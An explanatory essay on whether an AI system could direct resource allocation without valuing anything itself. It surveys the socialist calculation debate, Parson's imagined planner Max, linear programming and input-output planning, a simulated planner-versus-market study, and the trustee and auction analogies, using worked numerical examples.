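# AI-directed allocation of resources: can it serve people without human valuation, and whose values should it follow?

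## The claim that an AI planner lacks human valuation

An AI allocator is any AI system that decides or recommends how to divide scarce resources. It could be a program that ranks patients for donated organs, or an imagined system that directs a whole country's output. A common objection is that such a system values nothing itself, so it cannot weigh the trade-offs that matter to the people it is supposed to serve.

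Suppose a town council has £50,000 to spend on its elderly residents this winter. It can buy home-care visits at £25 each, food parcels at £10 each, or a mixture. The money covers 2,000 visits or 5,000 parcels, but not everything the residents could use, a condition economists call scarcity. Each visit therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative the council gives up to buy it. Here, that is the good two and a half parcels would have done. The council can't look this up as it can a price, because it depends on how much good a parcel does, and for whom.

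Residents will disagree about how many food parcels a care visit is worth. A widow who can cook but cannot get into the bath alone would give up several parcels for one visit, while her neighbour who has no food at home would not. Each has a preference, meaning her own ranking of the options, and the price list does not settle their disagreement.

To hand the decision to a computer, somebody has to write an objective function, a formula that scores each possible allocation and that the system tries to make as large as possible. A very simple one gives each parcel one point and each visit *w* points:

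score = *w* × visits + parcels, where 25 × visits + 10 × parcels ≤ 50,000

The part after the comma is a constraint, a limit that an allocation must respect regardless of its score. With *w* = 3, the computer spends everything on visits because they would score 6,000 points and parcels only 5,000. With *w* = 2, it buys only parcels because visits would score only 4,000. The council may dislike both answers and add a second constraint, such as at least 500 visits for people who cannot wash or dress alone. With *w* = 2, the computer would then buy 500 visits and 3,750 parcels. The computer does the arithmetic in each case, but it does not choose the value of *w* or the minimum number of visits.

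The council's budget is a single programme, the smallest scale at which an AI system might direct resources. At a larger scale, a system could set market rules, such as a tax on petrol or a subsidy for home care, and leave people to decide what to buy. At the largest scale, an AI planner would direct production and distribution for a whole economy. Scale matters to the objection because people would find it much harder to overrule an AI planner or meet their needs without it. With the council's budget, a councillor can overrule a bad spreadsheet the same day, and a resident who dislikes the result may still be able to buy her own groceries.

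### Parson's Max

Edward Parson's *Max* (2020) gives the fullest picture of what an AI planner might be. Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, calls his imagined AI system that runs the economy Max. He assumes that Max has unlimited computing power, which sets aside the old dispute over whether any computer could be powerful enough. He does not make the same assumption about data, which he thinks is the weakest part of the scheme.

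Max controls production but not consumption. People still choose what to eat and wear, partly because Parson regards those choices as too close to basic liberty to give up, and partly because Max needs to observe free choices to learn what people want. Goods are still scarce, so shoppers use money and face prices and a budget. Firms still exist, and many people still work, though fewer than today.

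One version of Max, Quantity Max, is an old-fashioned central planner that tells every firm what inputs it will receive and what output it must produce. Parson rejects this version because of managers' incentives, not a lack of computing power. Managers have some discretion and some private information, and they will use both to cut quality, skim off inputs or mistreat workers wherever Max cannot see. Another version, Price Max, sets every price and lets firms organise themselves to make a profit at those prices. That removes many of the bad incentives, but Max must now work out for itself everything that buyers and sellers reveal when they bargain.

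So Parson moves from planning the whole economy to a version he calls Pigovian Max, after Pigovian taxes, which charge people for harm their activity does to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now. Max then adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction to account for harms and benefits to outsiders, such as pollution or the spread of useful knowledge, and to remove profits that come only from market power. Parson also sketches a narrower Capital Max, which would steer only investment. He prefers Pigovian Max but admits that it looks more like a very thorough regulator than a replacement for the market.

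Max still needs a goal. If it only corrects for pollution, market power and missing information, Parson thinks it could perhaps manage without a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole group by combining the situations of its members. Max could even split the gains from each sale between buyer and seller in some fixed proportion. But to treat a poor buyer differently from a rich one, it needs an explicit rule about which outcomes are better.

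He builds that rule in two steps. First, Max needs a measure of how well each person is doing. Purchases are an imperfect guide, since people buy things that harm them and later regret it. Parson therefore proposes a personal AI assistant that learns a person's considered wishes by observing and asking, then passes on to Max only what bears on economic decisions. Second, Max adds these measures up across people, using weights. Parson suggests that four numbers might come close to fixing the weights: how much society dislikes inequality, how much it discounts the future, how much it dislikes risk, and how it trades material consumption against things like a healthy environment. A legislature could enact these numbers, parties could fight elections over them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could set them.

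This is a little less neat than it looks. A number for inequality aversion doesn't measure how much a bath is worth to the widow, so nearly all the hard valuation is left to the personal assistants, and Parson mostly assumes they succeed at it. He worries more about capture. Anyone who could tilt Max's objective even slightly would gain enormous power, and Max's appearance of neutrality might hide the change. Four public numbers leave little room for such favouritism, but many technical steps lie between the numbers and an actual price adjustment, and his only remedies for those are vigilance, transparency and a right of appeal.

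### The claim and four ways to read it

Written out as an argument, the claim that an AI planner cannot serve people because it lacks human valuation goes roughly like this:

1. Resources are scarce, so every allocation gives up one good thing for another.
2. To make these trade-offs well for people, an allocator must rank outcomes by what matters to people.
3. Only something that itself values outcomes can rank them in that way.
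4. An AI planner values nothing.
5. Therefore an AI planner cannot make these trade-offs well, and cannot serve human flourishing.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The first two are hard to deny, and many people would grant the fourth. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which people who make the claim tend to leave unstated. Premise 3 is not obviously true, since the council's computer was able to rank mixtures of visits and parcels using a number that someone else had chosen.

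People mean several things by the claim that an AI planner lacks human valuation, which may be why the claim survives. In *Коммунизм на открытом коде* ("Communism on open source"), the Russian newspaper Kommersant asked two commentators about Chinese interest in AI planning, and between them they made at least three different objections. Kirill Pshinnik, co-founder of an online university, replied that a neural network does not really understand what fairness is and cannot assess anything outside its assigned task. He concluded that the main question is who chooses its goals, data and criteria of success. Anton Sviridenko, director of an economics institute, replied that a planner would need to know all human preferences, including tastes, values and timing.

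Pshinnik's remark about fairness comes close to the complaint that the system cares about nothing. Answering that complaint requires an argument about whether an allocator has to care about outcomes to rank them on behalf of people who do, and collecting more data would not settle that question.

Sviridenko objects that the system does not know what people value. The objection would hold even if the planner were perfectly benevolent. It is largely a factual matter, so answering it requires evidence about what purchases, surveys and conversations reveal about people's values, and what they miss.

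Another objection is that what people value cannot be written as one formula, however much anyone knows. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* discusses Aaron Benanav's proposal for a "multi-criterial economy", one that pursues several criteria. *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, also in The Ideas Letter, objects that even in such an economy, Benanav's firms only choose among existing values, whereas people also discover new values while producing things. On this view, even a perfect record of today's preferences would be the wrong input. A defender of AI planning would have to show that a formula can leave room for conflict and revision, or that a planner can work without a single formula.

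The system might also have no authority to decide. Even if the council's program set every weight correctly, the neighbour with the bare cupboard could still ask who gave it the right to send the money elsewhere, and the accuracy of the weights would not settle that question. She is owed an account of who chose the objective, under what mandate, and how she can contest the result.

Of the objections to an AI planner, only the one that it does not care about people applies specifically to machines. A human official at the council presumably cares about the residents, but she does not know what each of them wants, she cannot reduce those wants to a number any more easily than a computer can, and she may spend the money only because elected councillors voted to let her. The objections that a planner lacks knowledge, a formula or a mandate are therefore reasons to distrust central allocation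 by anyone.

### Neurath, Mises, Lange and Hayek

The argument about knowledge is a century old. After the First World War, Otto Neurath proposed planning an economy in physical quantities instead of money, and Bavaria briefly tried part of his scheme. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, traces the debate to Ludwig von Mises's 1920 reply. Mises argued that if the state owns all the machines and raw materials, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and without prices a planner cannot tell which way of making something wastes the least. He made this argument while granting that planners might be intelligent and benevolent, as Sergio Martinez notes in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education.

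Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could find workable prices by trial and error, raising a price when stocks ran down and lowering it when they piled up. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people and changes too fast for any central planner to gather. In his final contribution to the debate, published after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy.

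Boettke and colleagues recall that the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner, who had thought Lange won the debate, conceded in 1990 that Mises was right. They add that some scholars have reopened the question since 2010.

### The revival of 2026

In August 2026 The Economist reported that some Chinese economists take AI planning seriously. According to *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), from the Russian broadcaster Vesti.ru, these included economists with ties to state planning, who expect advanced AI to bring China unprecedented prosperity. According to Kommersant, the reasoning is that AI systems can track purchases and inventories in real time and decide what to produce and how much, which would prevent shortages and surpluses and soften the effects of automation on jobs.

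Interest of this kind in China dates back to at least 2017, when Boing Boing's *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* described a proposal from Sichuan University to combine state-owned assets, online platform markets and planning informed by machine learning. This interest does not represent Chinese economics as a whole. Zhou Tianyong, in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform*, wants the government to loosen its controls on labour, capital and land, and warns that AI may concentrate income among the owners of the technology. Yanis Varoufakis, in *AI Is reviving Chinese Marxist economics* (2026), is far more sympathetic to the Marxist economists he describes, but he also ends by asking whether automation would bring human flourishing or a new elite. Better forecasts of demand would not settle that question, because it is about authority.

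Martin Sandbu, the Financial Times's European economics commentator, made the case that drew the most direct replies. *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) summarises and excerpts his article. It comes from the International Network for Democratic Economic Planning, a group that, judging by its name, favours planning. Sandbu suggests that if AI delivers even part of what its promoters promise, it could make a planned economy workable, which was never realistic in the twentieth century. His claim is about feasibility, and a workable planner could still have an objective that nobody should want.

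Some on the left think he has revived the wrong question. Evgeny Morozov, whose London lecture features in INDEP's *Recording Of Socialism After AI Talk By Evgeny Morozov Uploaded* (2026), argues that the contest moved long ago from calculation to creativity and experimentation. From the other side, Streetwise Professor's blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* repeats Hayek's point about scattered information. It also asks who would judge whether a planner's allocation was more socially desirable than the market's.

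Valentin Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, pointed out in a reply to the Financial Times that without money, ten goods can be exchanged in 45 different pairs, and a million goods in nearly 500 billion. He also cited an estimate by Lucas Engelhardt that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion consumers means solving 480 trillion equations, which would take the leading supercomputers about 10.5 quintillion years.

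These figures overstate the calculation Max would have to do. A planner that uses money needs one price per good, so a million goods require a million prices rather than 500 billion exchange rates. The 480 trillion figure is 80,000 goods multiplied by six billion people, with one equation for each combination. That calculation is for a planner that decides how much of each good every person gets, whereas Max leaves that choice to shoppers. The smaller job may still be too hard, but these figures don't show that it is.

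Boboc's better objection, following Hayek, is that people discover and reveal what they want by trading. A planner that abolished markets would therefore destroy the source of its own data, however much computing power it had. Thinking Machines, an AI company, had made a related argument in July, in a Wall Street Journal passage that DBx (2026) reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek. It argued that planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and often tacit (people use it without being able to put it fully into words), and that more intelligence at the centre does not change this.

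Quantity Max has no good answer to this objection. Pigovian Max concedes the point from the start, since it lets buyers and sellers set the first price before adjusting it. Even then, Parson argues, traders who expect the adjustment may bargain less hard or try to game the first price, and Max's starting prices would then no longer reliably reflect what people want.

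## How values enter an optimising planner

A planner that cannot rely on market prices can try to calculate scarcity instead. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed a method for this, linear programming, and applied it to Soviet planning. Linear programming finds the highest value an objective function can take under a set of constraints. It assumes that everything scales in proportion, so twice as many care visits take twice the labour and add twice as much to the objective function.

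### A plan for two goods

Take an economy that makes only food parcels and care visits. A parcel uses 1 unit of labour and 2 of materials, a visit uses 2 of labour and 1 of materials, and there are 120 units of each resource. The planner has to set two numbers, the quantity of parcels and the quantity of visits, which mathematicians call the decision variables. The limited resources give two constraints:

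labour: parcels + 2 × visits ≤ 120

materials: 2 × parcels + visits ≤ 120

So far nobody has valued anything. An engineer with no opinion about food or care could write down both lines, and they only separate the plans this economy can carry out from the plans it can't. To pick one of the possible plans, somebody has to add weights:

score = food weight × parcels + care weight × visits

A linear problem like this one always has a best plan at a corner of the range of possible plans, where two limits meet. This economy has four corners, so scoring each of them is enough to find a best plan.

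| Plan | Labour used | Materials used | Score with weights of 1 and 1 | Score with weights of 3 for food and 1 for care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 parcels | 60 | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| 60 visits | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 parcels and 40 visits | 120 | 120 | 80 | 160 |

With equal weights, the best plan is 40 of each, which uses up both resources. The shadow price of labour is how much the score would rise with one more unit of labour. With 121 units, the best plan becomes 40⅔ visits and 39⅔ parcels, and the score rises from 80 to 80⅓. The shadow price of labour is therefore 1/3, and the same calculation gives 1/3 for materials. We can use these prices to calculate the opportunity cost of a visit. A visit uses three units of resources, each worth 1/3 of a point elsewhere in the plan, so its opportunity cost is 1 point, equal to the point it scores.

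Now suppose the weights are 3 for food and 1 for care. The best plan is 60 parcels and no visits. Half the labour is unused, so another unit of labour would add nothing and its shadow price is 0. Another unit of materials would make half a parcel, worth 1.5 points, so the shadow price of materials is 1.5. A visit would use materials worth 1.5 points and score only 1, so the plan includes none.

The workers, the stock of materials and the recipes are the same in both cases, yet labour goes from being as scarce as materials to being worth nothing at the margin. A planner's measure of scarcity therefore depends on the values that people put into it.

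This is true even when the plan stays the same. With weights of 1.5 for food and 1 for care, the best plan is still 40 of each, but the shadow price of labour falls to 1/6 and that of materials rises to 2/3. An engineer who used these prices to decide what to invent next would try to save materials, because a unit of materials now appears four times as valuable as a unit of labour. Under equal weights, she would have had no reason to prefer saving one over the other.

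Kantorovich called his shadow prices "objectively determined valuations" (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024, *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*). The name is fair in that anyone who starts with the same goals and limits will get the same numbers, but it is misleading if it suggests that the numbers don't depend on anyone's values. Kantorovich's planner started from a target list of final goods instead of explicit weights, but the list affects which resources are scarce much as weights do. In the two-good economy, a target of three parcels for every visit would use up the materials and leave some labour idle, so labour would again have a shadow price of 0.

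Mises would have agreed with this part. Dapprich and Greenwood point out that in his original argument he granted that the planners had a list of targets that already reflected society's priorities. He also held that the value of labour, land and machines comes from the value of what they make. If people want more heating, for example, whatever goes into producing energy becomes more valuable.

Values can also enter as constraints. Suppose the weights are still 3 and 1, but the community requires at least 10 care visits. The best plan is then 55 parcels and 10 visits, which scores 175 instead of 180. Each guaranteed visit lowers the score by half a point, and the program can report this reduction. The plan will still include all 10 visits even if the weight on food rises to 300.

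### Why final demand is an input

In the two-good economy, people use everything that it makes. In a real economy, much of what firms make goes into making other things. The economist Wassily Leontief described this with the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *x* is the list of total outputs, one number for each good. *A* is a table of how much of each good goes into making one unit of every other good, so *Ax* is what production uses up. Final demand, *d*, is what is left for people to use.

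Suppose a loaf takes 0.4 kg of grain, and growing 1 kg of grain takes 0.2 kg of seed. If final demand is 100 loaves, the bakers need 40 kg of grain, and the farmers must grow 50 kg, because 10 kg of that is needed as seed. If final demand is 200 loaves, the farmers must grow 100 kg. In general, the solution is *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the table that leaves every quantity unchanged and the −1 marks the matrix version of division. Somebody has to supply the final demand, *d*, before the calculation can start. The equation can also be solved in reverse, to find how many loaves a given harvest leaves for people to eat, but that number doesn't show whether they wanted loaves.

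*Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (Samothrakis, 2024) reports that the Soviet planning agency Gosplan did something very similar by hand. The process took months of back and forth, and political demands fixed some quantities in advance. Samothrakis, a computer scientist who favours a limited form of planning, adds that the table *A* covers only goods that already exist. A planner using the 2023 table would have built a perfect 2023 economy by 2030, while market economies would have moved on to other goods.

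Once *d* is fixed, the arithmetic is not very hard. In *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services*, Samothrakis (2021) solved made-up systems with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds each on a desktop computer. Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist and advocate of planning, projected that a supercomputer could plan 200 million products over five years in 22 minutes, but planners like him have so far computed plans only for small test economies.

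Linear programming can solve Leontief's equation and also choose between ways of making the same good. Dapprich and Greenwood use this to answer economists of Mises's school, who say that computer planners assume they know the efficient methods. In Dapprich's model, the program starts with many workable methods and picks out the efficient combination, which is part of the job that Mises thought only markets could do. But they concede that the model plans whole sectors rather than individual firms, and somebody still has to list the methods.

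Dawid Megger, an economist on Mises's side, accepts part of this in *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems* (2025). He grants that an algorithm could work out which sets of goods a given stock of resources can produce, even without money or any other common unit. But he argues that it cannot produce a list of economic goods, since an object becomes an economic good only when somebody has a use for it. In the two-good economy, the algorithm could work from the two resource limits but could not supply the weights. Megger concludes that no centre can solve the economic problem, but this distinction shows only that valuations have to come from people. Whether people can pass enough of them to a centre is a separate question, which depends partly on how much of their knowledge is scattered or tacit.

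### Three sources for the weights

The main proposals for a planned economy mostly get the weight for each good from what people buy, report or vote for, instead of asking an official to set it. The proposals differ in what people have to supply.

In the design Oskar Lange set out in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), households buy consumer goods and choose jobs in ordinary markets, while a central planning board sets prices for machines and materials. According to the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the board tells the managers of state enterprises to plan just as private entrepreneurs would. The board searches by trial and error for the shadow prices that Kantorovich would calculate.

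In this scheme, the prices that shoppers pay serve as the weights on food and care, so no one writes an objective function. Those prices depend on income as well as need. If the people who need care visits are poor, visits will sell for a low price, and managers will move labour and materials into food parcels. This lowers the effective weight on care even though the need for care hasn't changed.

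The planner therefore still depends on people choosing what to buy and what work to do, and on somebody deciding how income is divided. The planning board also decides how much to invest, which means weighing consumption now against consumption later, and purchases of bread and shoes do not settle that question.

In 1993 Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell proposed replacing money with labour tokens, which workers earn according to the hours they work, spend in shops, and cannot transfer to anyone else. Dapprich and Greenwood describe two feedback loops that make the plan follow demand. In one, shops use trial and error to find the token prices at which their stock just sells out. In the other, planners compare each good's token price with the labour needed to make it, and raise the good's production target if the price is higher or lower the target if the price is lower.

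Suppose parcels sell for 1 token and visits for 3. In the two-good economy, a parcel takes 1 unit of labour and a visit takes 2. Visits sell for more tokens than the units of labour they take, so next month's target for visits goes up.

The weakness of this scheme is that it measures cost in labour time, which leaves out materials if they are a natural stock that nobody had to work to produce. If materials are the only scarce resource, a parcel uses twice as much of it as a visit does, yet labour accounting puts its cost at half that of a visit. Dapprich's version of the scheme therefore replaces labour costs with shadow prices.

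Last month's purchases are also an imperfect guide to what people will want next month, so some supporters suggest using machine learning to forecast demand. A good forecast would keep the shelves better stocked, but it would still only predict what people will buy with the tokens they have.

The people in this economy have to supply their hours of work and their purchases. They also need a political process for public goods such as street lighting, which nobody buys individually, and they have to decide who gets tokens. Paying tokens strictly for hours worked would leave the widow who needs help getting into the bath with none, unless her neighbours vote to grant her some. Dapprich and Greenwood note that socialists disagree about how to share out purchasing power because they disagree about what is fair.

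Samothrakis borrows his design from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns or plans a course of action that earns the most reward over time. His planner would provide basic goods directly to citizens and leave the rest to the market.

Every morning, factories report what they need to make various quantities of their products, and citizens report what they used and what they expect to need. The planner uses these reports to determine the current state of the economy, which in the simplest version is an inventory of goods. Overnight it recalculates how much to produce and how much to invest. A reward function, the counterpart of the objective function, scores the results, and a discount factor sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

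The reward function depends on what Samothrakis calls consumption profiles, which are standard baskets of goods. In his example of a village of 1,300 people, 800 have a profile with 3 units of milk and 0.1 of butter, and the other 500 have one with 2 units of milk and 0.2 of butter. The planner could learn such profiles from buying habits, direct questions or votes.

A planner can keep the problem manageable by assigning one basket of goods to many people. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020), a preprint on the same design, calculates that a planner serving 100,000 people individually, with 1,000 goods at ten levels of quality, would have to set a billion numbers. The drawback of shared baskets is that each citizen gets a group's basket rather than an individual one.

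The reward contains several more value judgements. Samothrakis scores deliveries by the worst-served good in the worst-served profile. A plan that gave one group only 40 per cent of its butter but supplied everything else in full would therefore score 0.4. Harms such as carbon emissions instead add up over time, with a weight for each kind. Somebody chose the worst-case rule for goods and the running total for harms, and somebody would have to set the harm weights and the discount factor.

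Samothrakis answers the objection that a planner cannot know what to produce by arguing that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter, electricity and health. That is plausible as a list of needs, but it doesn't establish how much of one should be given up for another. The residents in the council example all wanted food and care but disagreed about how many food parcels a care visit was worth. Samothrakis leaves scarce goods to the market, partly because individual preferences for them would be too hard to calculate. His planner therefore avoids many of the hardest trade-offs, which makes the design weaker evidence that a planner could make them.

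The design is also largely untested. His simulations solve Leontief-style equations and run a toy village that makes milk, butter and butter churns, but they do not train a reinforcement-learning agent. In the village simulations, villages that invested too little collapsed and never recovered after randomly losing part of their stock. The model assumes that everyone cooperates, so a factory that misreports its needs would go unnoticed.

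By 2024 Samothrakis had become more doubtful about the reward. He asks whether a pair of jeans is more valuable than 100 eggs, if the same resources could produce either. Money provides a ready answer, but he thinks it unclear what a planner should use in its place. He also argues that advertising and word of mouth create demand as much as they reveal it, so a planner could not treat demand as a fixed fact about human needs. His planning institution would draw many of its members from the public by lot, and would include a group that could veto any product it considered unethical, however much people wanted it. Citizens would thus submit daily reports and vote, and some would have the power to overrule the plan.

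### A simulated contest between planner and market

If people cannot agree on weights, one option is to try many sets and see whether planning does better under all of them. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) did this with a simulation of invented economies, each with 150 sectors.

The simulated planner receives demand data with some error, solves Leontief's equation for the outputs needed, and gives priority to sectors marked as essential. In the basic market model, 140 firms adjust their output over ten rounds as prices respond to shortages and surpluses. A second market model, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and a supply buffer.

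A separate part of the program then scores each system on eleven kinds of loss: unmet essential demand, total unmet demand, inequality between groups, poor quality, corruption, rights violations, logistics failures, lack of innovation, environmental burden, volatility and administrative cost. It adds up the weighted losses, so a lower total is better. The program draws 25 sets of weights at random, with some extra weight on essential demand and rights.

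In the ten economies that Fernández Salguero calls training worlds, the planner's mean loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.2679 for the meta-market and 0.3072 for the basic market. The planner beat the meta-market under every set of weights in every world, and it did about as well in five other worlds held back for testing.

Fernández Salguero does not think this shows that planning is superior, and gives several reasons:

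- The planner uses the full table of which sectors supply which, while the market firms never have to buy their inputs at all. The two systems do not face the same production problem.
- The program assigns firms to sectors at random and lets no new ones enter. In a typical world, 61 of the 150 sectors, or about 41 per cent, had no firm. The planner covers every sector automatically.
- The program fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so no scenario could reveal that it had violated anyone's rights.
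- The planner has a rule that raises essential supply towards at least 94 per cent of demand where capacity allows, and unmet essential demand is one of the losses that count most. The market models have no such rule, though real market economies can use reserves, rationing or emergency purchases.
- Four of the five types of world in the final test had already appeared in training, and none of the worlds uses data from a real economy.

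The most dramatic result came from a simulated fuel crisis, where unmet essential demand was 0.0767 under the planner and 0.6721 under the meta-market. The rule that gives priority to essential supply probably explains much of this gap, and Fernández Salguero attributes it to that rule rather than to planning as such. He ran another hundred simulated worlds and the planner did better in all of them, but this adds little support for planning because each world had the same advantages built in.

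The program uses the random weights only to score the results, after the planner has made its plan. The weights therefore show whether the ranking of the systems depends on them, not whether a planner can find out what people value. The planner's own values are in the list of essential sectors and the 94 per cent rule, both of which the programmer supplied.

Choosing the eleven components was itself a valuation. Random weights vary how much each component counts, but anything missing from the list has zero weight in every draw. Leisure is not on the list, so an economy could score well even if everyone worked sixty hours a week.

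The scales also affect the total. If unmet demand can range from 0 to 1 while administrative cost stays between 0 and 0.1, then with equal weights unmet demand can change the total ten times as much. Fernández Salguero calls the scales arbitrary because nobody has established that one unit of corruption is as bad as one unit of pollution.

He also doubts that rights belong in the sum, because a large enough gain in output could then outweigh violating them. He proposes discarding any outcome that violates basic rights and comparing only the rest. Rights would then be a constraint, like the minimum of 10 care visits, but people would still have to decide which rights to include and what counts as a violation.

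## Whether an allocator must itself value anything

In every design so far, people supply the values, through purchases, reports, votes or weights, and a program works out the rest. If an AI planner cannot serve people because it lacks human valuation, this division of labour must fail. That objection depends on the premise that only something that itself values outcomes can rank them by what matters to people. Economists who follow Mises have made the best-known case for this premise, although his own argument supports it less than they suggest.

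### Mises on valuing and calculating

In his 1920 essay, Mises argues that anyone who satisfies one need instead of another makes a judgement of value. These judgements only rank things. A woman can prefer a bath to a hot meal, but there is no unit for measuring how much more she values the bath. A ranking is enough for simple choices. Mises writes that a community choosing between 1,000 hectolitres of wine and 500 of oil needs no calculation, because it only has to decide which it wants.

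The difficulty begins when the community must decide how to make the wine. Hardly anyone has a direct preference between steel and cement. In a market, firms bid for both, and the resulting prices draw on the valuations of everyone who trades and express them in one unit, money. Mises objected that a planner who owns all the materials and machines has no such prices to calculate with.

Mises admitted that calculations in money leave some things out. Someone working out whether a waterworks would pay can count the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil only as lost tourist traffic. He thought people had to weigh the beauty directly, and that neither a socialist state nor Robinson Crusoe could avoid this choice.

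This can seem like a strong argument when applied to AI. If people show what they value only by choosing and exchanging, a machine that wants nothing and owns nothing has no valuations, and by abolishing trade it would also lose the evidence of what everyone else values. Mises Wire's *The Economics of Value* similarly argues that genuine valuation requires voluntary exchange, and that an AI system in control of all production could not exchange anything because it is not a consumer.

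But Mises's argument does not depend on whether the planner values anything. In 1920 he took the planners' targets as given, and in his 1949 treatise *Human Action* he supposes that a mysterious power makes everyone agree with the director of a socialist economy about which ends to pursue. The problem, he writes, "has nothing at all to do with the valuation of the ultimate ends". In another chapter, *The Impossibility of Economic Calculation under Socialism*, the director wants to build a house and can choose among several methods, each of which takes different materials, labour and time. He knows what he wants but cannot tell which method costs least. Mises even grants him a market in consumer goods, which shows him what shoppers will pay but gives him no prices for materials and machines.

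The director in Mises's argument is a human being with wants of his own, and they don't help him allocate resources. If Mises is right, giving an AI planner feelings would not help it either. If he is wrong, and shadow prices can replace market prices, the planner can use them without having feelings.

It also matters little that an AI system is not a consumer. A construction company isn't a consumer either, but it buys steel every day. Its owners are consumers, and their wants ultimately explain its purchases. Because the owners do the valuing, the company's purchasing software doesn't have to.

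### Phelan and Kiesling on having something at stake

*Can Entrepreneurship Be Learned by Intelligent Machines?* (Phelan, 2020) offers a better defence of the premise. Steven Phelan, a professor of entrepreneurship, points out that an entrepreneur who builds the wrong thing can lose her savings, reputation and livelihood, and he thinks the prospect makes her careful. A machine risks nothing and places no inherent value on one combination of resources over another. In every AI task up to 2020, a person had specified which outcomes mattered. Phelan thinks an economy in which machines determined what was valuable would be a disaster.

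He adds that entrepreneurs need "empathic accuracy", the ability to infer what other people think and feel, and he doubts that a computer can have it without knowing what it is like to be human. Mises Wire's *AI Lacks the Entrepreneurial Intelligence to Plan an Economy* makes the point about stakes more bluntly, arguing that only someone who has a future can decide to improve it and that computers do not have a life.

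The economist Lynne Kiesling quotes Phelan in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* to distinguish computing from economic calculation. A computer processes data already collected. Economic calculation, as she uses the term, means discovering what a resource would be worth in its other uses. That depends on people's preferences and the judgement of whoever knows the situation, which faster processors do not supply. She concludes that AI cannot perform economic calculation without human input.

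Her conclusion is weaker than the premise it seems to support. A machine that needs people to supply values may still serve them well once they have. The council's program needed only a weight on each care visit to find the best mixture.

Phelan goes further than Kiesling. He expects a machine to allocate badly even with good instructions, because it lacks shame, guilt, hunger and pain. He presents this as his belief and gives no evidence that systems without these feelings are more reckless. He was writing in 2020 about programs built for one narrow task, such as playing a video game, so his doubts about what machines can infer about people need testing again on current language models.

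A stake in the outcome does two things. It motivates people who might otherwise get bored or take the money for themselves, whereas a program can compare suppliers properly for the ten-thousandth time without fearing ruin. But losses also take resources away from people who judge badly, and Mises regarded this daily test of entrepreneurs as one of the market's main strengths. A council could arrange a similar test without the machines needing feelings, by running two programs in different districts and giving more of next year's budget to the one whose residents fared better. A single AI planner for a whole economy would have no rival to lose the budget to. This is a serious objection to such a planner, but it applies equally to a ministry that plans the whole economy, even if its staff fear failure.

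Another version of the argument concerns goals. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, distinguishes a speed camera, which responds to fixed conditions, from a chess program, which works out how to reach a fixed goal, and from a person, who can abandon her goal and, for example, leave the office to go to the lake. He argues that an AI planner would resemble the chess program. It would propose policies, predict their results and rank them by goals that somebody else had set. It could not pursue goals that nobody had written into the plan, as entrepreneurs do.

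Martinelli wants to show that planning is impossible in principle, whatever the technology. To do so, he makes two large assumptions in a footnote: that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and that an automated system's goals always depend on the attitudes of its developers or users. His own classification also poses a problem for his argument. He classes employees and managers with the chess program in their economic role, since they pursue goals set by a boss or shareholders. So agents who do not choose the goals already do much of the allocating in a market economy.

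### Trustees and auctions

Suppose a trustee manages a fund for the benefit of his niece, who loves sailing, while he hates boats and would much rather she learned the piano. He can still pay for sailing lessons, and he would be a poor trustee if he bought a piano instead. He ranks the options by her valuation rather than his own.

Almost everyone a human planner serves has wants the planner does not feel. A council official who arranges help for an old woman who cannot get into the bath alone has never been in her situation. Mises made the general point in *Human Action*, where he wrote that no man is qualified to declare what would make another man happier. If an allocator had to feel other people's wants to serve them, no human official could do the job either.

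Someone who accepts the premise can answer that the trustee does value something, since he wants to do his duty or at least avoid being sued. The example shows that an allocator need not share the valuations it follows, but it leaves open whether an allocator could allocate without valuing anything.

A sealed-bid auction closes that gap. Suppose the council has one care visit left this week and has given every resident the same number of tokens. Three residents bid 40, 30 and 18. The visit goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid, 30. Her own bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays, so she does best by bidding what the visit is worth to her. If she tried to save tokens by bidding 29, she would lose a visit she valued at 40 and could have had for 30.

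A spreadsheet can run this auction without valuing anything. It ranks the three residents by what each would give up for the visit. The ranking has limits, since a resident who saved up her tokens can outbid one in greater need, but these come from the tokens and not from the spreadsheet's lack of values. So the premise that an allocator must value something in order to rank is false as a claim about all ranking.

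Mises made a similar point about economics in Econlib's edition of *Human Action*, writing that "science does not value" but gives people the information they need for their valuations. He was describing an adviser, but an AI allocator might also make the decision.

### A case the weights did not foresee

The auction works because the residents know what they are bidding for and the rules cover everything that happens. Following supplied weights is a different task from judging a case that nobody considered when setting the weights.

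Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* illustrates the difference with a bank manager. A local business owner asks her to extend his loan, and she senses that something is wrong, perhaps from his posture, the rhythm of his speech or some change since their last meeting. She could not list the cues. She also has to weigh the bank's money, her own reputation, a long relationship and her obligations to her employer, with no formula for combining them into one number.

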